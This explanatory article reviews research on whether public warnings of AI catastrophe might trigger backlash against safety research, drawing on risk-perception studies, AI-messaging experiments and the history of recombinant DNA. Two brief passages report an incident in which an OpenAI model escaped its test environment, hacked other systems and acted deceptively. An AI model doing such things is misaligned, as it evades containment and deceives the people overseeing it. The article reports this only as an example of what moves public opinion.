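# Could catastrophe warnings about AI provoke a backlash that harms safety research?

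## How a warning can turn people against a technology, or against those who warn

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), monitoring systems in use, and testing by outsiders. Many people in the field also warn the public. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Catastrophe messaging means public statements, like this one, that a technology could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

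People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually hope to win support for safety research, and often for limits on the companies that build AI. But their warnings could also harm safety research. For example, a public frightened by the warnings might press a university to end experiments that train small language models to study how deception arises in them. Or legislators who find a warning absurd might cut the budget of a government testing centre that employs several people who signed it. In both cases safety research would lose trust, money or freedom to work, while capabilities work (the research, engineering and construction that make AI systems more powerful or more widely used) may carry on as before.

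### Two kinds of backlash

The laboratory and the testing centre suffer for opposite reasons. In a backlash against the technology, which threatens the laboratory, a fearful public believes the warning and turns on AI and everyone who builds, funds or studies it. This can harm public-interest science, as it did when European opponents of genetically modified crops tore up field trials run by public institutes. In a backlash against the warners, which threatens the testing centre, scornful legislators disbelieve or resent the warning and punish the people who gave it and anyone associated with them. A poll that finds rising fear of AI is therefore evidence about the danger to the laboratory but almost no evidence about the danger to the testing centre, which might even be safer in a fearful country. Both reactions can occur at once, in different parties or professions.

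Ordinary regulation belongs in neither category. Many people who warn about AI ask for licences, compulsory tests or a halt to the training of stronger systems. If a government then imposes these measures, the warning has worked, even if the measures are bad policy. Counting that as backlash would make every successful warning a failure by definition. A law that restricts access to powerful models, for example, is harder to classify, because it may be exactly what campaigners wanted and still lock out the independent researchers who need those models for their tests. It makes sense to judge such a law by whether it burdens work that the campaigners meant to protect.

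### The chain from warning to harm

For a warning to damage safety research, several things have to happen in order:

1. People hear the warning.
2. Their beliefs or feelings change.
3. Blame settles on a target that includes safety researchers.
4. Institutions act on that blame, through budgets, laws, permits or appointments.
5. Safety research loses more from those acts than it gains from the attention.

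The whole sequence is less likely than any single step in it. If each step followed from the one before it 80% of the time, the whole sequence would occur about a third of the time. Nobody has measured the real figures, so this only illustrates how a series of plausible steps can lead to a doubtful conclusion. A bigger difficulty is that the outcome the warners hope for also begins with people hearing the warning and becoming worried, and someone newly worried about AI may want the research either stopped or greatly expanded.

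Research on risk perception, which developed around disputes over nuclear power and industrial chemicals, best covers how warnings change beliefs and feelings. Fewer studies cover the later steps, through which those changes reach institutions.

### Dread, and the feeling behind a judgement of risk

The American psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the danger. The ratings clustered around two factors, which Slovic described in *Perception of risk* (1987). Dread risk covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. Unknown risk covers hazards that seem new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict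 regulation, and unknown risk was less closely related to those demands.

Catastrophe warnings about AI closely fit the definition of dread risk. They describe a danger that would kill everyone, that nobody could control once it began, and that a few companies impose on the rest of the world. AI is also new, and its makers admit that they do not fully understand their own models. These features suggest that people would place AI near nuclear power, but this is an inference from the wording of the warnings. Surveys that apply the same rating method to AI, such as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), concentrate on how risky, beneficial and valuable people judge AI to be, and leave out dread and novelty. Familiarity could make AI seem less like nuclear power to people who use a chatbot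 every day for tasks such as writing letters. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), a questionnaire for measuring perceptions of threat, also treats a perceived threat as necessary but not sufficient for fear.

A warning about a technology's risks may also make it seem less useful. Riskier things are probably more beneficial on average, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet the riskier something seems to people, the less useful it seems. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people base both judgements on a general feeling of liking or disliking. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic.

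In one experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, for risk and for benefit. Half of them had only about five seconds per item, which left little time to reason. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for these students and −0.12 for those who had more time. In another experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text on either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. A paragraph on nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph didn't mention benefits.

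In the 657 trials behind these averages, the text moved the rating it was meant to move only half the time, and in 16 per cent of trials that rating went the wrong way. Where the text did work, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, so both ratings moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all trials. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and a stricter statistical method. It again found a negative link between judgements of risk and benefit, except that a text about low benefits did not make a technology seem riskier. Judgements of risk also moved more readily than judgements of benefit. Efendic and colleagues stress, however, that neither their study nor the original shows that feeling is the cause. People might instead reason that a dangerous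 technology must be worth less on balance.

For the question of backlash, what people turn against matters more than why they do. Participants in these experiments rated technologies, not the people whose job is to make them safe. A fall in AI's general standing could hurt an interpretability laboratory if the public sees it as part of "AI", but might raise the laboratory's standing if the public sees it as something like an inspectorate. The affect heuristic doesn't predict which view people will take.

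### When precautions raise concern

Many officials expect a precaution to reassure people, but people may also take it as a sign that the danger is real. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) compared these predictions in experiments about the radiation from mobile phone masts.

In October 2003 Wiedemann and Schütz gave short texts to 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read that an international commission considered existing exposure limits adequate. Some then read about one of three precautions: a recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible, demands by local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to tighten its limits tenfold in places where people spend long periods. On a seven-point scale, those who had read about a precaution rated themselves as feeling more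 threatened than those who had not. The difference was statistically significant for the Swiss limits and for the demands about schools and hospitals, and narrowly missed significance for the recommendation to keep exposure low. Wiedemann and Schütz acknowledge that the effect was small; their reported statistics imply that the precaution texts account for about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

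Half the participants also read a sentence reporting that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was enough. This was the closest thing in the experiment to a scientist's warning, and it had no measurable effect, though Wiedemann and Schütz suspected that the sentence may have been too weak. News that somebody had acted, or demanded action, did raise concern.

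In their second experiment, some of the 84 participants read that local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts go, and the rest did not. The offer did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health. An outside testing scheme for AI could conceivably have the same effect, even though some people see such schemes as a way to earn trust. But a sample of 84 mostly young Austrians is weak evidence for that conclusion.

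Later work mostly supports the finding on concern. A 2018 experiment, *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, opens with a review in which most earlier studies find that news of precautions raises perceived risk. The review also cites a study in which people grew more worried after reading any brochure on electromagnetic fields, even a purely technical one, which suggests that merely mentioning the subject may alarm people. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, accepted that news of precautions raises concern and tested whether it would help to remove the apparent contradiction between "the limits are safe" and "take care anyway", or to explain how well the precautions work.

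A single question about how threatened people feel may be too crude a measure, because it cannot separate the risk people see if nobody takes precautions from the risk they see if somebody does. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, a 2025 study of messages about 5G networks, makes this distinction. A message could raise the first and lower the second. For AI, that would be close to what a supporter of safety research wants the public to think, that AI is dangerous if neglected but manageable with work. Researchers have since run experiments on AI warnings themselves, which are better evidence on AI than studies of 5G.

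### How alarm spreads, and where blame lands

Experiments show a text to one reader at a time, but most people meet a warning second-hand, after others have shortened it, sharpened it or argued over it. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes a framework in which information about a hazard passes through "stations", such as the scientist who assesses the risk, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station filters and interprets the message, then passes on a version that may be stronger or weaker. The message tends to grow stronger when there is a large volume of information, when experts dispute it openly, when it is presented dramatically, or when its words or images carry associations of their own, as the mushroom cloud does. At least two of these conditions hold for warnings about AI, which are dramatic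 and concern a danger that experts publicly disagree about. Kasperson and colleagues expected such disputes to heighten worry where people are already afraid.

They also argued that people read events as signals about what may follow. A train crash that kills many may cause little stir beyond the victims' families, because everybody understands trains, but a small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar if it suggests that the managers have lost control. One of their examples of a strong signal is a regulator or company official resigning "in conscience", which the public takes to mean that managers are hiding the risks. The resignation post about AI that spread in September 2026 is this kind of signal.

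The consequences can spread well beyond those responsible. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French makers of the same cheese at first celebrated their rivals' misfortune. Then worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made the cheese. Safety researchers could likewise be hurt by a backlash against AI companies, even if they expect the public to distinguish between the two. Under the framework, amplification can also lead to safety improvements, and societies often play down serious hazards, as they did with smoking and indoor radon. Because it allows for all these outcomes, the framework does not predict much, and Kasperson and colleagues offered it as a "fledgling conceptual framework" that still needed testing.

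In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) explain more exactly how a belief can spread because it already seems popular. They call this an availability cascade. It starts from the mental shortcut of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Two social processes then spread the belief. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others appear to hold, and so add to the number who appear to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people endorse the belief in public to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they think in private. The more people repeat the claim, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, officials or companies that try to start such a process on purpose availability entrepreneurs.

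This mechanism works whether or not the claim is true. Kuran and Sunstein write mainly about scares over minor risks, but they accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto long-neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. A cascade can also hurt either side of a dispute, since it can spread the claim that AI could kill us all or the claim that the people who say so are cranks. Cascades may also stay local, within a profession or a core of activists. A reputational cascade among the staff of one political party could do great damage to a publicly funded testing centre without showing up in national polls.

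Some alarms leave a lasting stigma, a mark of danger or wrongness that makes people avoid a technology, place or group whatever the measured risk. The word is ancient Greek for a mark placed on a person to signal disgrace, and Gregory, Flynn and Slovic extended the idea to technologies in a 1995 article. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1999) points out that stigma can be useful, for example when it drives customers away from a restaurant that has poisoned people. Its value is harder to judge while the facts are in doubt. By Christmas 1995, British beef consumption had fallen by a fifth over fears that "mad cow disease" could infect people. Kunreuther and Slovic still considered the science inconclusive when they wrote, but researchers have since established that people did catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef.

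Kunreuther and Slovic's account of the Alar scare comes closest to the worry about AI. In 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, could cause cancer. Millions of Americans stopped buying apples, and growers claimed losses of more than 100 million dollars. Kunreuther and Slovic suspect that CBS wanted to push the Environmental Protection Agency into action, not to hurt the growers. If so, the warning harmed people it was not aimed at. Safety researchers are less directly involved in the hazard than the growers, who had used the chemical, but they work with the models that the warnings are about, often inside the companies that build them.

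Safety research can also be the source of the alarm. Kunreuther and Slovic argue that formal risk assessment creates stigma even when it is done well. The same animal tests can yield a statement that a chemical carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, or that the permitted dose is some 250,000 times smaller than one that caused no observed harm. People find the first statement more frightening. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that assessors should expect this side effect and be open about their uncertainty, not that they should stop assessing risks. Much the same applies to an AI researcher who publishes a percentage chance of extinction. Slovic (2009) later warned in *Talking About Recycled Water*, a paper for the water industry, that an industry's own vocabulary can stigmatize its product.

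Trust strongly affects who gets blamed. In a 1993 study, Slovic asked students how various invented news items about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news changed their ratings more than good news did. Kunreuther and Slovic conclude that trust grows slowly and that one mishap can destroy it. The students were only predicting their own reactions, and to an industry that many people already distrusted, so the size of the asymmetry may not carry over to other fields. If it does, it threatens both AI companies and the people who warn about AI. An employee who accuses a company of hiding dangers may destroy trust in its safety team as well as its management. A researcher who predicts a catastrophe in a particular year loses trust if it doesn't happen, and that trust may take a long time to return.

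### From opinions to budgets

Most of these experiments last a few minutes and measure attitudes on a seven-point or ten-point scale. None followed a research group to see whether it kept its grant. Work on stigma comes closer to measuring real losses because it counts sales, but researchers have still disagreed about whether attitudes lead to such losses. Metz disputed the claim that stigma from a nuclear-waste repository might cause serious economic losses in the surrounding region. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory replied in *Stigma happens* that much of Metz's evidence consisted of errors and misreadings, and maintained that the effect was important.

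Public alarm can also affect apple sales more directly than it affects safety research. Shoppers can easily buy pears instead, and a million such decisions can make apple sales collapse without anyone planning it. Safety research gets its money from a small number of government officials, philanthropists and company executives, who may follow public opinion, ignore it or act against it. They may leave budgets unchanged even when a large majority says it is worried about AI, and a few of them can end a programme without any shift in the polls.

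To show that a warning harmed a research field, researchers would need dated records of the field's funding, posts, permits and legal powers, and the reasons decision-makers gave for changing them. They would need the same records for capabilities work, because cuts that hit everyone in a recession are not evidence of backlash. They would also have to separate the warning's effects from those of other events at the time. Kasperson and colleagues built their framework largely around accidents and discoveries of contamination, and Kuran and Sunstein write that a salient event generally triggers a cascade. A warning about a catastrophe that has not happened lacks such an event, so it may be a weaker trigger than the theories suggest. When an accident does follow, it is very hard to tell how much of the reaction the warning caused.

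## Experiments on what AI-risk messages do to people

In recent years, researchers and campaign groups have shown people warnings about AI and measured their opinions afterwards. These studies cover the first two steps by which a warning could harm safety research: people hear it and change their minds. Very few also measure whom people blame or what research they would be willing to fund.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

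Critics of catastrophe messaging often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, a second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

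The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the 0.31-point rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. This difference did not recur in the larger third experiment. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

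This is good evidence against the distraction argument, at least for opinions measured within minutes of reading. It is less reassuring about backlash, because if extinction warnings add to people's other worries about AI without replacing them, people worry more overall, and all of that worry could contribute to a backlash against the technology.

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three experiments, including feelings towards AI, support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. They did not measure trust in AI researchers or support for funding research, so their data don't show whether people who become more afraid of AI become more or less willing to fund safety research.

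A full argument in person may be more persuasive than five headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard University and then took questions and objections for about 50 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, although 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

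So this audience did not turn against the cause, but its members had chosen to attend a talk about extinction. People who would find such a talk absurd or offensive probably stayed away. The audience's starting estimate was already about three times the average that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The study also had no comparison group, one of its two investigators was the speaker, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report more concern.

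### Which messages move people to act

Extinction seems to be a weak theme for campaigners who want people to act on their worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one that would most encourage them to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would encourage them least. Jobs and children ranked highest. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

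This method ranks messages well but cannot measure how much any of them achieves. Each time someone picks one message as the best, they must pick another as the worst, so some messages end up with negative scores even if all 18 make people more eager to act. The test also had no control group that saw no messages. The result therefore doesn't show that warnings of extinction put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues write that a movement built around catastrophic risk might be "even counterproductive", but their test could not have detected that.

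They also have a stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work at the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. In the paper, they openly seek a public movement that will demand rules for AI, and they recommend building it on jobs and relationships, themes Seismic had already identified in its own polling. They don't want to play down the danger, since they think extinction is a real risk, but they think warning people about it is a poor way to recruit them.

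A warning that leaves people indifferent is a much smaller problem for safety research than one that makes them angry, because it wastes the campaigners' money but doesn't give anyone a reason to cut a laboratory's budget.

Focus groups in July and August 2026 came closer to showing how people resist a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions that the message-testing firm held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences please or annoy them. The script moved from present problems to future catastrophes and then to policies, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

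In the first round, people supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners for these policies could leave extinction out of their messages without losing much support. But none of the six policies would pay for safety research, so we can't tell from this finding how people feel about funding it.

The first script also argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had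 a "sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

These sessions suggest that a real incident can provide the trigger that a warning alone lacks, but the evidence is weak. The firm's summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client, and the script for the second round had other changes too. The firm recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", which suggests that the client, if there was one, wanted to win support for regulation. Still, the conservatives' response is a useful clue about partisan division. The people giving the warning didn't persuade them, but they grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing the whole case.

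*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study of preferences for regulation, is consistent with this. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Their views on who should make the rules, and at what level, differed less from other people's. The study did not experimentally vary how worried people were, so this is only a correlation. It suggests that worried people mostly want AI to be safer, which would be good for safety research if they see it as part of the remedy.

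### Trust in AI scientists and support for their funding

Americans already have a lower opinion of AI scientists than of other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed national surveys of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults each. The surveys included 13 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, such as whether scientists are competent, whether they cut corners and whether their work brings benefits. Higher scores in the table are more favourable.

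| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all questions | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

People rate AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. Their biggest worry is that AI scientists' work creates unintended consequences, a concern shared by people who warn of catastrophe. We can't tell from these surveys whether the warnings caused the distrust, because the first survey to cover AI took place in February 2024, nine months after the extinction statement, and there is no earlier score for comparison. Fear for jobs or dislike of technology companies could produce the same ratings. The scores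 did not change significantly between February 2024 and February 2025.

Conservatives rate climate scientists far lower than liberals do, which makes it easier for politicians to attack them. The political gap in ratings of AI scientists was much smaller in early 2025, and had narrowed from 0.48 a year before. If there was a backlash against the people warning about AI at that time, it had not yet split the public along political lines.

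None of these questions distinguishes people who make AI more powerful from people who test it for dangers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. Researchers at universities and non-profits were among the more trusted sources, though one person in five trusted nobody. This suggests that people distinguish between kinds of AI researcher, and that researchers outside AI companies may be better protected from a backlash.

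Support for funding is similarly hard to interpret. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Although 48.6 per cent put AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society, more people supported federal funding for research that involves AI (46.5 per cent) than opposed it (32.2 per cent). Support was higher among Democrats (54 per cent) than Republicans (45 per cent). But "research that involves AI" could mean a cancer study, a more powerful chatbot or a test for deception, and people may feel very differently about each.

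Walter and colleagues found that in 2025 the best predictor of support for federal funding of AI research was the belief that AI science brings benefits, followed by the belief that AI scientists are credible. Political ideology added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for these beliefs. The affect heuristic implies that a warning that makes AI seem more dangerous also makes it seem less useful, which could reduce support for AI research in general. But the warning might increase support for safety research, because a larger danger makes research into that danger more valuable.

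A simple experiment could test whether extinction warnings reduce support for AI safety research. Researchers would show a warning to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone how much they trust AI safety researchers and how much public money those researchers should get. Few if any such experiments exist. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a survey experiment on news about AI with 1,491 Americans, but it examined trust in AI rather than trust in the people who study it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults that measured willingness to act on different AI harms.

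The closest evidence on funding comes from experiments on other policy topics. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested whether personalized AI-generated scenarios could make distant policy risks feel closer. The scenarios strengthened attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by more than half a standard deviation. On science funding, the effect was only 0.16 standard deviations compared with an ordinary written scenario, and a statistically insignificant 0.10 compared with a placebo. One possible reason is that people already had settled views on science funding. Few people probably have settled views on funding for AI safety research, so a warning might shift their attitudes more, toward either support or opposition.

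Research on other emotional reactions to AI warnings is also scarce. One of these is reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to be pushing you. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, collected objections to the 2023 extinction statement organized by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Many objectors disliked the comparison with other threats; one wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities warned that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but added that these objectors might still support action on AI risk. Hopelessness has been studied even less. A psychiatric review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, suggests that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen fears about humanity's future, but it offers no experiment showing how often this happens or whether it makes people give up.

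Warnings may also harm the scientists who give them. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a study from outside AI, the way scientists talk about risk affects how credible people find them and what politics people think they have. For AI safety researchers, that effect could matter more than any change in how much people fear AI.

### Frightening messages about health and climate

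Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *Fear Appeals*, a textbook chapter, describes the theory researchers now use most, which Kim Witte proposed in 1992. In Witte's model, people first judge how serious a threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems serious enough, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could do it. If they think it would and they could, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever raised it.

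On this account, a terrifying message without a workable remedy is the most likely to cause a backlash against the warners. The measured effects of frightening messages are milder than this theory predicts. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they told people what to do and that it would help, but they still worked without this advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

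The meta-analysis is probably the best general evidence against the idea that scaring people is self-defeating. It may not fully apply to AI, because people frightened by an article about superintelligent AI have no equivalent of getting vaccinated against a disease and can do little except press a government or a company to act. The meta-analysis also found stronger effects for one-off actions than for repeated ones, and political campaigning usually takes repeated effort.

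The threat of death may itself affect how people react to a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*, a health study, argues that people respond to the prospect of death both consciously and unconsciously, and that this helps explain why some fear appeals produce unhelpful behaviour.

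Climate change is a closer parallel, because individuals cannot solve it alone and its worst consequences lie in the future. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, gave 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, a news article about global warming that ended either in devastation or with possible solutions. Among students who firmly believed that the world is just, those who read the bleak ending became more sceptical about global warming. In a second experiment with 45 people, some participants first unscrambled sentences about the world being fair. After watching an alarming video, they were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer argued that the prospect of innocent children suffering conflicts with a belief in justice, and that people resolve the conflict by doubting the threat.

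Warnings about AI describe an even more unjust outcome, in which everybody dies because of what a few companies did, so the same mechanism could make some people dismiss them. But the two samples are too small to be strong evidence. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them, a doom message about the consequences of climate change, increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention. But it also reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that earned real money for planting trees.

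A doom message about AI could likewise spread widely and still leave people less inclined to do anything demanding, which counting shares and views would not reveal. The tree-planting result is some evidence that doom messages about climate discourage people, but not that they make people hostile towards climate scientists. The study's effects were also small overall and depended on the outcome measured.

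### One exposure and years of warnings

In all the AI experiments described here, people saw a message once or in a single session. Outside the laboratory, the same person may see similar warnings for years from campaigners, company heads and news reports, and may hear friends dismiss them. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single video that the group paid another creator to make had 1.6 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

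This makes the effect of repetition hard to estimate from a survey. By February 2024, when Hoes and Gilardi began their experiment, many people in their control group had probably already seen headlines about AI and extinction. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first ones. Consistent with this, nine of the 15 people in the Harvard audience who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, compared with seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal. Repeated warnings might therefore have less and less effect. They might also become more persuasive, because a claim seems more plausible as it becomes more familiar, or they might irritate people who barely noticed the first few. An experiment with a single exposure can't show which of these happens.

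Short experiments also leave out what happens between warnings. An incident such as the OpenAI model's escape can make earlier warnings look correct, and a failed prediction can discredit them. Opponents have time to organize, and a party leader can lead supporters to drop a view that both parties had shared. To measure such changes, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly over years, asking about safety researchers as well as AI.

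## Genetically modified crops in Europe

European officials have counted the field trials, approvals and research grants for genetically modified (GM) crops over three decades of controversy. Their records show whether public alarm affected a field's research and funding, which short experiments cannot show. Scientists make a GM organism by changing its genes, for example by inserting a gene from another species. The scientists who developed the first of these techniques publicly warned about it in 1974, and their field suffered almost no harm.

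### The scientists' own warning

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that such bacteria could escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most people doing this kind of work were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks.

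Some of their colleagues worried more about the harm caution could do to research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who spoke at a 1973 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Black argued that safety precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available" and slow cancer research.

Later that year, participants in a conference on nucleic acids decided to take their concerns to the public, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. *Trust in Science* describes the letter that Berg and other leading molecular biologists published in *Science* and *Nature* in July 1974, which called for a temporary, voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal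 viruses, including some that cause cancer.

The better-known second meeting at Asilomar followed in February 1975. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organized it. They invited lawyers, physicians and journalists as well as biologists. The participants agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of containment, and so lifted part of the ban. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces how the European Molecular Biology Organization advised on guidelines for the new research in Europe.

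In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax the rules in 1978, as more experiments were done without the feared harm. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The warning provoked some hostility. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and members of Congress soon drafted bills to regulate such work nationally. But Congress passed none of the bills, and the halt in Cambridge lasted only months. Early in 1977 the city accepted the recommendation of a panel of residents to let the experiments go ahead with extra safeguards.

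Berg and his colleagues asked for a narrow, temporary pause, and within a year they had a plan for continuing safely. This fits the finding from health campaigns that frightening messages work better when they include a remedy. It also helped that a funding agency could loosen its own guidelines without a legislature's approval. The scientists were also lucky. If a modified bacterium had made people ill in 1977, the 1974 letter might have looked like proof that they had known of the danger.

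### Mad cows, soybeans and potatoes

GM crops reached European shops at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government, which had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"). In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, an analysis of two decades of opinion surveys, Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010) describe a crisis of confidence in technology and regulation during the 1990s, which they attribute to BSE, contaminated blood and other apparent failures by regulators.

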